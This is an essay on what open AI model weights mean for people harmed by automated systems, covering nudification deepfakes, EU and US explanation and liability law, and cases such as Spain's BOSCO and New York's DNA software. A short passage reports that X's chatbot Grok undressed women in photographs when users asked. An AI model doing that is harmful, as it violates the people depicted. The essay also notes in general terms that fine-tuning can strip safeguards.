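The teacher has a better chance with the sites that distribute modified models. Hugging Face and Civitai, which specialises in image models, have policies that let them restrict or remove harmful ones. Removal makes a model harder to find and obtain, which matters because most users depend on someone else's modification. But users may upload the model again on another site. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, which was hosting them.

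Many models also never appear on a public site. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who make image models as a personal pursuit, mostly of subjects such as anime characters and hairstyles. Twelve shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those shared them nowhere else. Nothing suggests these people made abusive images. But if an abuser shared a model in the same way, the teacher would not know it existed or whom to ask to remove it.

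She may not find a model of herself to report. Someone who wants many pictures of her may train a model on her photos, but a general nudification model needs only one photo and contains nothing about her. To get a general model removed, she has to persuade the site that the model itself is unacceptable, and she may not know which model produced the image.

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply an amendment to its AI Act that bans nudification apps and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Developers can't avoid the ban by making an app open-source, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the responsible national authority, which can impose large fines. The teacher can therefore complain without having a contract with the app's operator or any evidence about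 the app's weights.

An authority can enforce the ban against a company that advertises an app or sells subscriptions, but it will struggle to find an anonymous operator abroad. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts individuals from its duties on deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so the police are more likely than these authorities to deal with a man who runs a downloaded model at home. It is less clear how far the ban covers a general image model whose safeguards someone else has removed, and the ban is too new for anyone to know how strictly authorities will enforce it.

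She can ask the site that published the image to remove it. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This is often the fastest help she can get, and it works the same way whether the model that made the image was open, closed or unknown.

### Hosts that don't act, and data that stays at home

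Hosting a model protects people only if the company running it is willing to intervene. In January 2026 users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it often did. Grok ran on the company's servers, so the company could have blocked the requests at once. It first limited image generation to paying subscribers, and only later announced a block on such edits of real people. The women in the photographs were in some ways better off than the victims of a downloaded model, because they, journalists and regulators all knew which company to blame, but the women still had to wait for that company to act.

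Companies can also lose control of models they host. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards by fine-tuning a hosted model through the developer's own service, and that providers see little of what customers do with the answers. If Town A sent its files to a hosted model, the provider might see from its logs that the model flagged the claimant, but it would not see that the town stopped her payment or that her document was in the post.

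A town that runs the model itself is still responsible for the whole system. A claim against the town is simpler in one respect than it would be with a hosted model, because the town can't blame a change the provider made without telling it. A court can order the town to stop using the system, and the town's own staff can carry out the order.

Running a model locally can also protect her privacy. A benefits file may contain her income, her address and letters from her doctor. If the town sends it to an AI company, that company's staff may be able to read it, thieves have another place to steal it from, and a court may order the company to hand it over. Local hosting avoids this, and Tse and colleagues list it among the benefits of open weights for cases in which sensitive data has to stay on particular premises. (The town's security may of course be worse than the company's.)

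But local hosting also means that no outsider can see how the model is used. The claimant is probably still better off, provided that the town keeps its own logs and an ombudsman can demand them. The teacher is worse off, because the computer that keeps her photo private belongs to the man who made the image.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the choices they controlled. Developers control training, testing and the decision to publish. Hosting sites control what they check and whom they let download a model. The builder of a product decides what data it can reach, which actions need human approval and what it records. Users answer for deliberate misuse. Several of them may share responsibility for one incident.

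Buytaert gives an example from his own field, a fraudulent website built with Drupal. The site's owner is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, including when it warns site owners to upgrade. By the same reasoning, Meta would be responsible for a serious fault in Llama that it knew about and concealed, and Town A would be responsible for suspending payments without a telephone call. This suits the claimant, because the organisation most responsible for her loss is also the one that wrote to her.

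Buytaert would allow publication by default and let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, and expressly excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release that crossed "red lines" on cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation or loss of control over AI. Neither test would stop a release because of sexual deepfakes, however many people they harmed.

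There is a good argument for setting the bar this high. A general image model has many harmless uses, and people determined to make sexual images can use models that are already public. But such a high bar means the developer can prevent abuse only before release. It can leave sexual images and pictures of children out of the training data, so the model never learns to combine them. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of knowledge, and that fine-tuning on enough new data can undo any safeguard. Filtering would therefore make abuse harder but not end it.

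The principle is also harder to apply when the person with the most control is anonymous. He chose the photo, ran the model and sent the picture, so most of the responsibility is his, but the teacher may never learn his name. She does know where to find the site that hosts the model, and Buytaert's comparison with drink-driving suggests she might hold it responsible too. A drunk driver is to blame for the crash, but in many American states a bar that served him when he was visibly drunk can also be liable. A site that keeps offering a nudification model after a victim has reported it is in a similar position to the bar.

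## What do legal rights to explanation and redress gain from open weights?

A teacher who complains to a regulator about a nudification app doesn't need to know about the app's weights. People refused a loan or a benefit by an AI system often don't need to know about its weights either. The law gives them rights against the organisation that made the decision, whichever model it used. They may be able to demand their data, an explanation and a human review. Open weights can help them check what the organisation tells them. But EU law excuses some open-source developers from supplying information that the organisation could have used to explain its decision.

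### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with her requires it, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Even then, she can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data and, for such decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

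Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to name the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

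If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not have explained a score that it had not calculated. The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. It left the German judges to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

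The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on this finding of fact. An agency whose score is only one of several things a bank considers might therefore fall outside Article 22. So might Town B, where a caseworker telephones the claimant before deciding anything. Town A, which suspends payments automatically, almost certainly falls within it. (The organisations suing the French benefits fund make a similar argument about its risk scores.)

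A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has the applicant's data and can calculate her score itself, so it cannot send her to a credit agency for an explanation. She usually has no right to an explanation from the model's developer, which never receives her application.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's credit automatically, had rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the rating. In October 2019 a federal court found that it had not done so. The company had told her little except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it disclosed suggested her credit was very good.

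The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the court's decision, so CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should give her:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

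The Vienna court asked how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. "The mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" would not satisfy that right. Nor would a detailed description of every step, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The company must make clear which of her data it used and how, even if the calculation is complicated. The Vienna court could accept an account of how far the result would have changed with different data.

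Publishing a model's weights doesn't satisfy a deployer's duty to explain its decisions. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.80, and it scores one applicant at 0.74. The bank might tell her that a debt on her file lowered her score, and that without it she would have scored 0.86. She could understand this and, if the debt belonged to someone else, challenge it. If the bank instead sent her a link to the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, she would have a formula far more complex than any credit agency's but no explanation of her score.

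The ruling concerns complex formulas, though. The benefits formula has only three weights, and a letter that listed them beside the claimant's own figures might well be enough. An applicant also may not be able to insist on seeing the weights, because the Court repeated official guidance that a company does not always have to disclose the full algorithm.

Published weights would have helped CK more later in the dispute, when she had an explanation and reason to think it was false. If the company had used a public formula, an expert could have checked whether it really gave those data equal weight. The expert could also have recalculated her score from her own data, with less need for other people's scores, which raised privacy problems. The list would still have been useful for checking that the company actually applied the public formula.

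Publication also lowers a second obstacle, trade secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is in fact secret, so a company can't claim that protection for weights anyone can download. It can still claim it for its own fine-tuning, instructions or threshold. The Court held that the company must then give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against CK's. It also found that an Austrian rule that generally put business secrets first was incompatible with the GDPR. CK can therefore have someone examine a secret formula on her behalf. But the Court ruled more than five years after the federal court's decision, and her case then had to go back to Vienna.

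The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act did not change these GDPR rights. A separate bill that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would reword Article 22.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 22 of the GDPR gives little help to someone whose case a human decided with a model's advice. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for such cases. It lets people ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have affected them significantly and relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, and those that public authorities use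 to decide on essential benefits.

In Town B, the caseworker would have to explain what the score was, how it influenced her and why she decided as she did. The published weights contain none of this. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by a computer alone would normally rely on the GDPR instead.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right under Article 85 to a ruling on their own case. A GDPR complaint is stronger in this respect because the data protection authority's decision on it is legally binding and a court can review that decision in full, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in the SCHUFA case.

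The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | What it offers an affected person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | A complaint to the market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | An explanation from the deployer | 2 August 2026, but possibly of no use before 2 December 2027 |
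| Article 26(11) | Notice that a listed high-risk system helps to decide about her | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(6) | Logs that the deployer keeps for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 before December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that legislators postponed three sections of the Act. Article 86 is in none of them, but one contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until that date, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which already exists.

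The Act makes a further concession for older systems. If a bank's system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems apply to the bank only once the system's design changes significantly. As worded, the concession would also cover the duty to explain, so a bank's customer could wait indefinitely for an explanation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, so the claimant in Town A might wait until then.

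Open weights could prolong that wait. A bank that rents a closed model may have to redesign its system when the supplier withdraws the model, and a large enough redesign would bring the system under the Act. A bank with a downloaded copy can run the same model for decades. Its customers would keep their GDPR rights throughout.

### What open-source developers need not supply

The AI Act's exceptions for open-source AI reduce what developers and suppliers have to provide, but they don't change a deployer's duties to notify people and explain its decisions.

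| Exception | Who benefits | What a deployer may lose | What an affected person may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | Providers of open-source systems outside the Act's high-risk, prohibited and transparency categories | Very little, as the Act asks little of such systems | Grounds for a complaint under Article 85 |
| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of open-source components other than general-purpose models | A written agreement on information, technical access and help | An account of faults that began in the component |
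| Article 53(2) | Developers of open general-purpose models without "systemic risk" | Documentation written for firms that build on the model | Details of training and testing that an authority could have requested |

The exception in Article 2(12) matters least to someone refused a loan or a benefit, though it looks the broadest. It exempts open-source AI systems from the whole Act, unless someone supplies them or puts them into use as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or its transparency rules for things like deepfakes. Putting a system into use includes building it for oneself, so if Town A downloads a model and turns it into a system for stopping benefits, it can't rely on the exception. The town also becomes the system's provider, which brings heavier duties.

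Article 25(4) normally requires a company that supplies part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools and components under an open-source licence are exempt. A small scoring model or a face recogniser would probably qualify for this exemption. A bank that built on such a model would have no right under this article to ask its developer which groups of people the model had been inaccurate for. The bank would have to test the model itself, which the weights make possible, and the quality of the explanation an applicant received would depend on those tests.

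The exemption does not cover general-purpose models such as Llama or Kimi, which can do many different tasks. On a literal reading, their developers must make written agreements with the providers of high-risk systems even if the weights are public. Article 25(4) doesn't explain how a developer would do this with people it doesn't know who download the weights.

Article 53(2) makes a separate exception for general-purpose models. Developers of these models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they trained and tested the model, and describe its capabilities and limitations to firms that build on it. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it. It still has to publish a summary of the training content and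 have a copyright policy. In effect, the Act accepts public weights in place of some documentation. This is reasonable for an engineer, who can test the model directly, but it serves an applicant poorly, because the developer's test results might have shown in a few pages that the model made more mistakes about people like her.

The most powerful models do not qualify. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is

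operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × fragments of training text

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the line after about

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion fragments

Developers have trained other large open models on more text than that. Moonshot's restrictions on commercial use may rule out the exemption for Kimi anyway. Developers of smaller models with permissive licences are most likely to benefit, and a bank or a town can run those models cheaply.

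An exempt developer must still cooperate with the authorities, and the Commission can request any further information it needs to check compliance. But developers outside the EU that meet the same conditions are also exempt from appointing a representative there. An authority investigating a benefits system built on a foreign model may have to contact the developer abroad to request documents that the developer never had to prepare.

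### When a defective model causes an injury

The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product and lets people claim compensation for defective products without proving that anyone was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, even if it got the software for free. If a volunteer's speech recogniser, used in a commercial medical scribe, drops a drug allergy from a patient's notes and a doctor then prescribes that drug, the patient can claim from the firm that sold the scribe but not from the volunteer. The firm may also be liable for failing to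 install an update needed for safety.

The outcome is less certain when a large company gives weights away. Supplying software in exchange for money counts as commercial, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data, for most uses of that data. A free release can also form part of a company's business, and courts will have to decide when it does.

An injured person often can't prove what went wrong inside a product. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the directive lets her ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer disobeys, the court presumes that the product was defective. Public weights could help the patient make her claim plausible, because an expert could run the same model on similar recordings and show that it omits drug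 names. Once she has an order, she can get evidence about the actual product, such as its logs and later training, whether its model is open or closed.

Open weights could occasionally hurt a claimant's case. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. A manufacturer might argue that the difficulty isn't excessive when anyone can download the model.

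None of this helps the loan applicant or the benefits claimant. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own. The Commission had proposed another directive to make it easier to sue over other AI harms, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The applicant could still claim compensation under the GDPR if the bank harmed her by breaking that law.

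### Reasons and appeals in the United States

Americans have had a right to reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to know which agency supplied it, see the report for free and dispute mistakes in it.

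Rules that require lenders to explain credit refusals apply equally to open and closed models. If a lender says an applicant has too much debt, and her credit report lists a debt that isn't hers, she has enough information to contest the refusal. A lender that uses a large language model may find it hard to identify the true reasons, but if it has the weights, its engineers can at least test variations of her application.

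Colorado has tried to regulate automated decisions more generally, passing a broad AI law in 2024 and replacing it before it took effect. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, applies to technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Companies will have to explain an adverse outcome within 30 days (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026).

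People in Colorado will also be able to correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But many of the industries most likely to use the technology are exempt, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy organisation EPIC. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant who gets no explanation can't sue for one.

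She can still sue for discrimination under older laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says that developers and deployers may then be liable according to their relative fault, and that neither can use a contract between them to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Published weights could be useful evidence of who was at fault, because an expert could run the original model and check for the same bias. Finding it there would suggest that the developer was at fault, while finding it only in the lender's version would suggest that the lender was.

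In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, to people harmed by high-impact AI. This instruction gives individuals much less than a right they could enforce in court. It also depends on how an agency classifies its system, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not class the PATTERN risk score as high-impact. Prisoners and benefits claimants may have other rights of appeal under the laws that govern their cases, and those don't depend on the model either.

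### One refusal, two models

The loan applicant's file contains a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Suppose she lives in the EU, her bank introduced its system in January 2028, and the system refuses her automatically. In the first version of her case, an outside vendor scores her at 0.74 with a closed model on its own servers. In the second, the bank runs a small open-source scoring model itself, without changing the weights, and gets the same score.

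| | Closed model at a vendor | Open model at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the bank uses AI | Yes | Yes |
| Who owes her an explanation | The vendor, if the bank relies strongly on its score | The bank |
| A copy of her data | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy of the weights | The vendor can claim it, and an authority or court then decides | The bank can't claim it |
| An independent recalculation | Only if the vendor, an authority or a court allows it | Possible, if she also knows her inputs and how the bank prepares them |
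| Information the bank gets about the model | The Act requires a written agreement with the vendor | Whatever the developer chose to publish |
| Human review and correction | Yes | Yes |

If everyone behaves properly, the two cases go almost the same way, and she never needs the weights. The bank tells her that it used AI. She asks for her data, finds the debt and asks for a correction. Someone at the bank checks, has the score recalculated, gets 0.86 and approves the loan.

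They differ if the bank resists, for example by telling her that the debt made no difference. With the closed model, she can complain to the data protection authority, which has the power to demand the calculation from the vendor, but such a dispute can take a long time, as CK's case did. With the open model, her adviser can run both versions of her file in a few minutes and attach the results to the complaint. The bank then has to explain why results from its own model appear to conflict with what it told her. The authority still has to act, but it starts with evidence, and the bank may make her a better offer before it does.

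The open model can also leave her worse informed. If she asks why the model counts debt so heavily against applicants, the vendor in the first case may have test results that it must share with the bank. In the second case, the developer may have published nothing about it, and the bank may never have checked.

Her advantage in a dispute largely disappears if the bank has trained the model further on its own past loans. She then has to ask the authority to obtain the bank's weights, just as she would have asked it to obtain the vendor's if the vendor hadn't published them.

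## When has disclosure led to a changed decision?

A loan applicant who asks an authority to obtain her bank's weights hopes that someone will find a fault and that the bank will then reverse its refusal. Outsiders have examined several systems that make decisions about people, and some of those people later got money back or moved up a waiting list. But in the six cases below, which range from electricity discounts to liver transplants, the institution often changed its decision for reasons that had little to do with disclosure.

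### Spain's electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. A household applies to its electricity company, which uses the energy ministry's BOSCO program to check whether the household qualifies. The decision is automatic and comes with no reasons.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry for the source code in 2018. In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), it reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed faulty software, a complicated procedure and unexplained refusals, so the figures do not show how many people BOSCO wrongly rejected.

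The ministry did not answer the request. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical documentation and test results but not the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. That year, without the code, Civio revealed that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, according to *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio has since published documents that include a functional description of BOSCO and a set of use cases. Someone who knows the subsidy rules can compare those rules with documents like these.

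Courts refused to give Civio the source code of BOSCO in 2021 and again in 2024. The government's experts had warned that publishing it could let someone mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines or reach data held by the tax agency (*The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, 2024). In September 2025 Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the ministry to hand over the code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). By Civio's account, the judges found that the lower courts had accepted the experts' warnings without weighing them against the public interest. The judges gave less weight to intellectual property because the state owned the program and did not sell it. They also thought that an error in BOSCO could deny thousands of people a benefit, whereas an official's mistake would affect one.

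The ruling gave Civio a right to the code but did not give any household a discount. *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, an analysis in the legal publication El Derecho, explains that the court did not review individual refusals. BOSCO's result is only a step towards the electricity company's decision on the bill, so a household would have to challenge that decision separately, under consumer law, against a company that had merely passed on the ministry's result.

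At the end of 2025 the ministry still hadn't delivered BOSCO's code, and Civio planned to have the ruling enforced in 2026. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances lawsuits over digital rights, described a 25,000-euro grant to help Civio challenge other agencies that resist the ruling. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) does not mention whether the code had arrived. Nobody is known to have found anything in the code, and all known errors date from before the ruling.

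Such delays are common in Spain. Civio documented 324 transparency rulings that central government had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 that regional and local authorities had not obeyed.

Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, proposes a way to avoid years of litigation. He argues that a program that determines official decisions does the same job as a regulation, so the state should have to publish it like one. Most Spanish legal scholars have so far rejected the comparison. One of them, Huergo Lora, likens such programs to individual administrative acts and thought the early rulings against Civio were correct. Boix Palop admits that machine-learning models are harder to understand than regulations, so he wants the state to disclose their training data too.

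### DNA evidence in New York

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. FST estimated how strongly a sample pointed to a suspect:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the results if the suspect contributed DNA) / (probability if a stranger did)

A laboratory usually tests several places in the genome and multiplies their ratios. If three places gave ratios of 20, 10 and 0.05, the combined ratio would be 20 × 10 × 0.05 = 10. The third place counts in the suspect's favour. If the program left it out, the combined ratio would be 200, and the evidence would look twenty times stronger to the jury.

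For more than five years, courts sided with the laboratory when defence lawyers asked to have an expert review the software. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the source code was relevant, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. ProPublica reports that she was the first judge to make the laboratory give the code to the defence, though she barred both sides from sharing or discussing it.

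The defence expert, Nathan Adams, found a function in FST that discarded data under certain circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* says this contradicted the method the laboratory had presented in testimony and in published papers. Outsiders could not have learned of the function from those papers. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* adds that the function could drop evidence helpful to the defence, and measures its effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) quotes a finding that the flaw tended to "overestimate the likelihood of guilt".

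This is the clearest of the six cases in which disclosure exposed a fault. But the fault emerged when the code was disclosed to one defence team, under a court order that kept it secret from everyone else. Caproni lifted the order in late 2017 after a motion from ProPublica, which put the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software (ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*). The laboratory had phased out FST earlier that year.

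By then it had used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases. Anyone convicted with its help could now have an expert check the calculation, but had to find a lawyer and go back to court. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted FST's results without first holding a hearing on whether scientists accepted the tool. The court left the conviction in place because it considered the error harmless. It isn't known how many people, if any, FST's flaw has helped to clear.

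### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The usual formulas also use age and sex, and in the United States they long used race. The formula that many laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied the result for a Black patient by 1.159.

Researchers published the formulas in medical journals and included a race term from 1999 onwards, because Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine levels. Laboratory reports commonly printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as a doctor explains in HCPLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. Thousands of doctors could see the race adjustment and work out its effect.

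For a patient with failing kidneys, the effect could be serious. American patients who aren't on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a patient's result without the race term is 18, the formula gives

18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9

and she does not qualify. To reach 20 with the race term, her result without it has to fall to 20 / 1.159 ≈ 17.3. If her kidneys lose three points a year, she starts waiting about eleven months later than a patient of another race with the same blood test, age and sex.

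Medical students, doctors and patients pushed to remove the race term, arguing that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body. The protests against racism in 2020 made it harder for medical institutions to put off responding. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race (HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*). Having an alternative mattered because hospitals needed another way to estimate kidney function as soon as they stopped using the old formula.

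After the recommendation, patients still needed the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant waiting lists, to restore the waiting time they had lost. Its ban on formulas that include race took effect in July 2022, according to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024). That December, its board unanimously approved *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* (2022), which allowed Black candidates to regain lost time.

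UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains that every transplant programme had to identify the Black candidates whose starting date depended on the old formula, recalculate their results and apply on their behalf to OPTN, the network UNOS ran. Patients therefore did not have to discover the problem themselves. Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient who sat on the kidney transplant committee, spoke up for the change.

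HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 candidates regained 51,061 years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. The median was 1.7 years each, but the mean was about 2.4 because some candidates regained far more. The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* reports that the policy was associated with about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients. The study behind these figures compared groups over time and was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Other patients moved down the waiting list when these candidates regained time.

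Openness helped hospitals make the correction OPTN had ordered, because they could put an old blood test into a public formula and see when the patient should have qualified. But the old formula had been public for more than twenty years before the ban, and publication had not been enough to remove its race term.

### Who gets a liver in the United Kingdom

Since 2018 the UK has offered most livers from deceased donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the scheme, calculates it as

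benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

and counts only the next five years. NHSBT ranks patients whose blood group and weight suit the liver by this score, from highest to lowest.

In an invented example, a 30-year-old woman could expect to live 3.6 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a benefit of 0.9 years. A 62-year-old man could expect 2.4 without and 4.1 with, a benefit of 1.7, so he gets the liver. She might live another forty years with a new liver, but the score counts only the first five. It can favour older patients even though they do worse than younger ones after a transplant, provided that the difference is larger without one.

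NHSBT publishes the coefficients, so doctors outside the team that built the score could enter patients of different ages and compare the results. In 2023, transplant doctors and researchers argued over the score in letters to The Lancet. In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) answered responses to their earlier criticism. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled how age affects a patient's ranking under the score.

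After the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients, but death rates also became equal across age groups and fewer people died soon after joining the list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* defends the scheme on similar grounds, reporting that deaths on the list fell in its first two years and survival after transplants was no worse. People who want each patient on the list to have the same chance of surviving can call this a success, while those who think a death at 30 takes more from a person than a death at 62 can call it unfair. Both sides can use the coefficients to work out what the score does, but not to determine which standard is right.

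These critics were only partly outsiders. They worked in transplant medicine and knew what a plausible result looked like. Ian Rowe, a Leeds doctor who co-wrote both papers, is also listed in NHSBT's paper on updating the score. A patient on the waiting list could have downloaded the same coefficients but might have had nobody to ask about them.

NHSBT has since reviewed the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity that worked with it, said the review would decide whether to keep the scheme in its current form. In April 2025, patient charities jointly asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for NHSBT to share it more transparently (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). They asked for this years after the coefficients became public, which suggests that patients had got little from the published numbers. It is unclear whether the review has changed how the score treats age.

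### Rotterdam's list of suspects

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some had to send in bank statements, while inspectors visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

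The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 information requests to authorities in a dozen countries and chose Rotterdam because it disclosed the most. The reporters obtained the material in stages, and each stage let them answer different questions.

| Material | What it let the reporters do |
|---|---|
| Training code | See how the city built the model and what checks it had written |
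| List of inputs and their importance | See that the model used age, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, among 315 inputs |
| Trained model file | Calculate the score of any real or invented person |
| Training data | See which characteristics occur together in real people, and test the model on them |

With the code, the reporters found a script for testing whether the model flagged particular groups too often. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, that it had never run the script. Nobody can calculate a score from the training code alone, because it contains instructions for building a model, not the finished model. The importance list ranks inputs by how much they affect scores, but it doesn't show whether a given input raises or lowers them.

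Rotterdam released the model file in autumn 2022. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of charts instead. The reporters found the data in the page's source code, without names or postcodes. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that other authorities rarely disclose nearly this much, even by accident.

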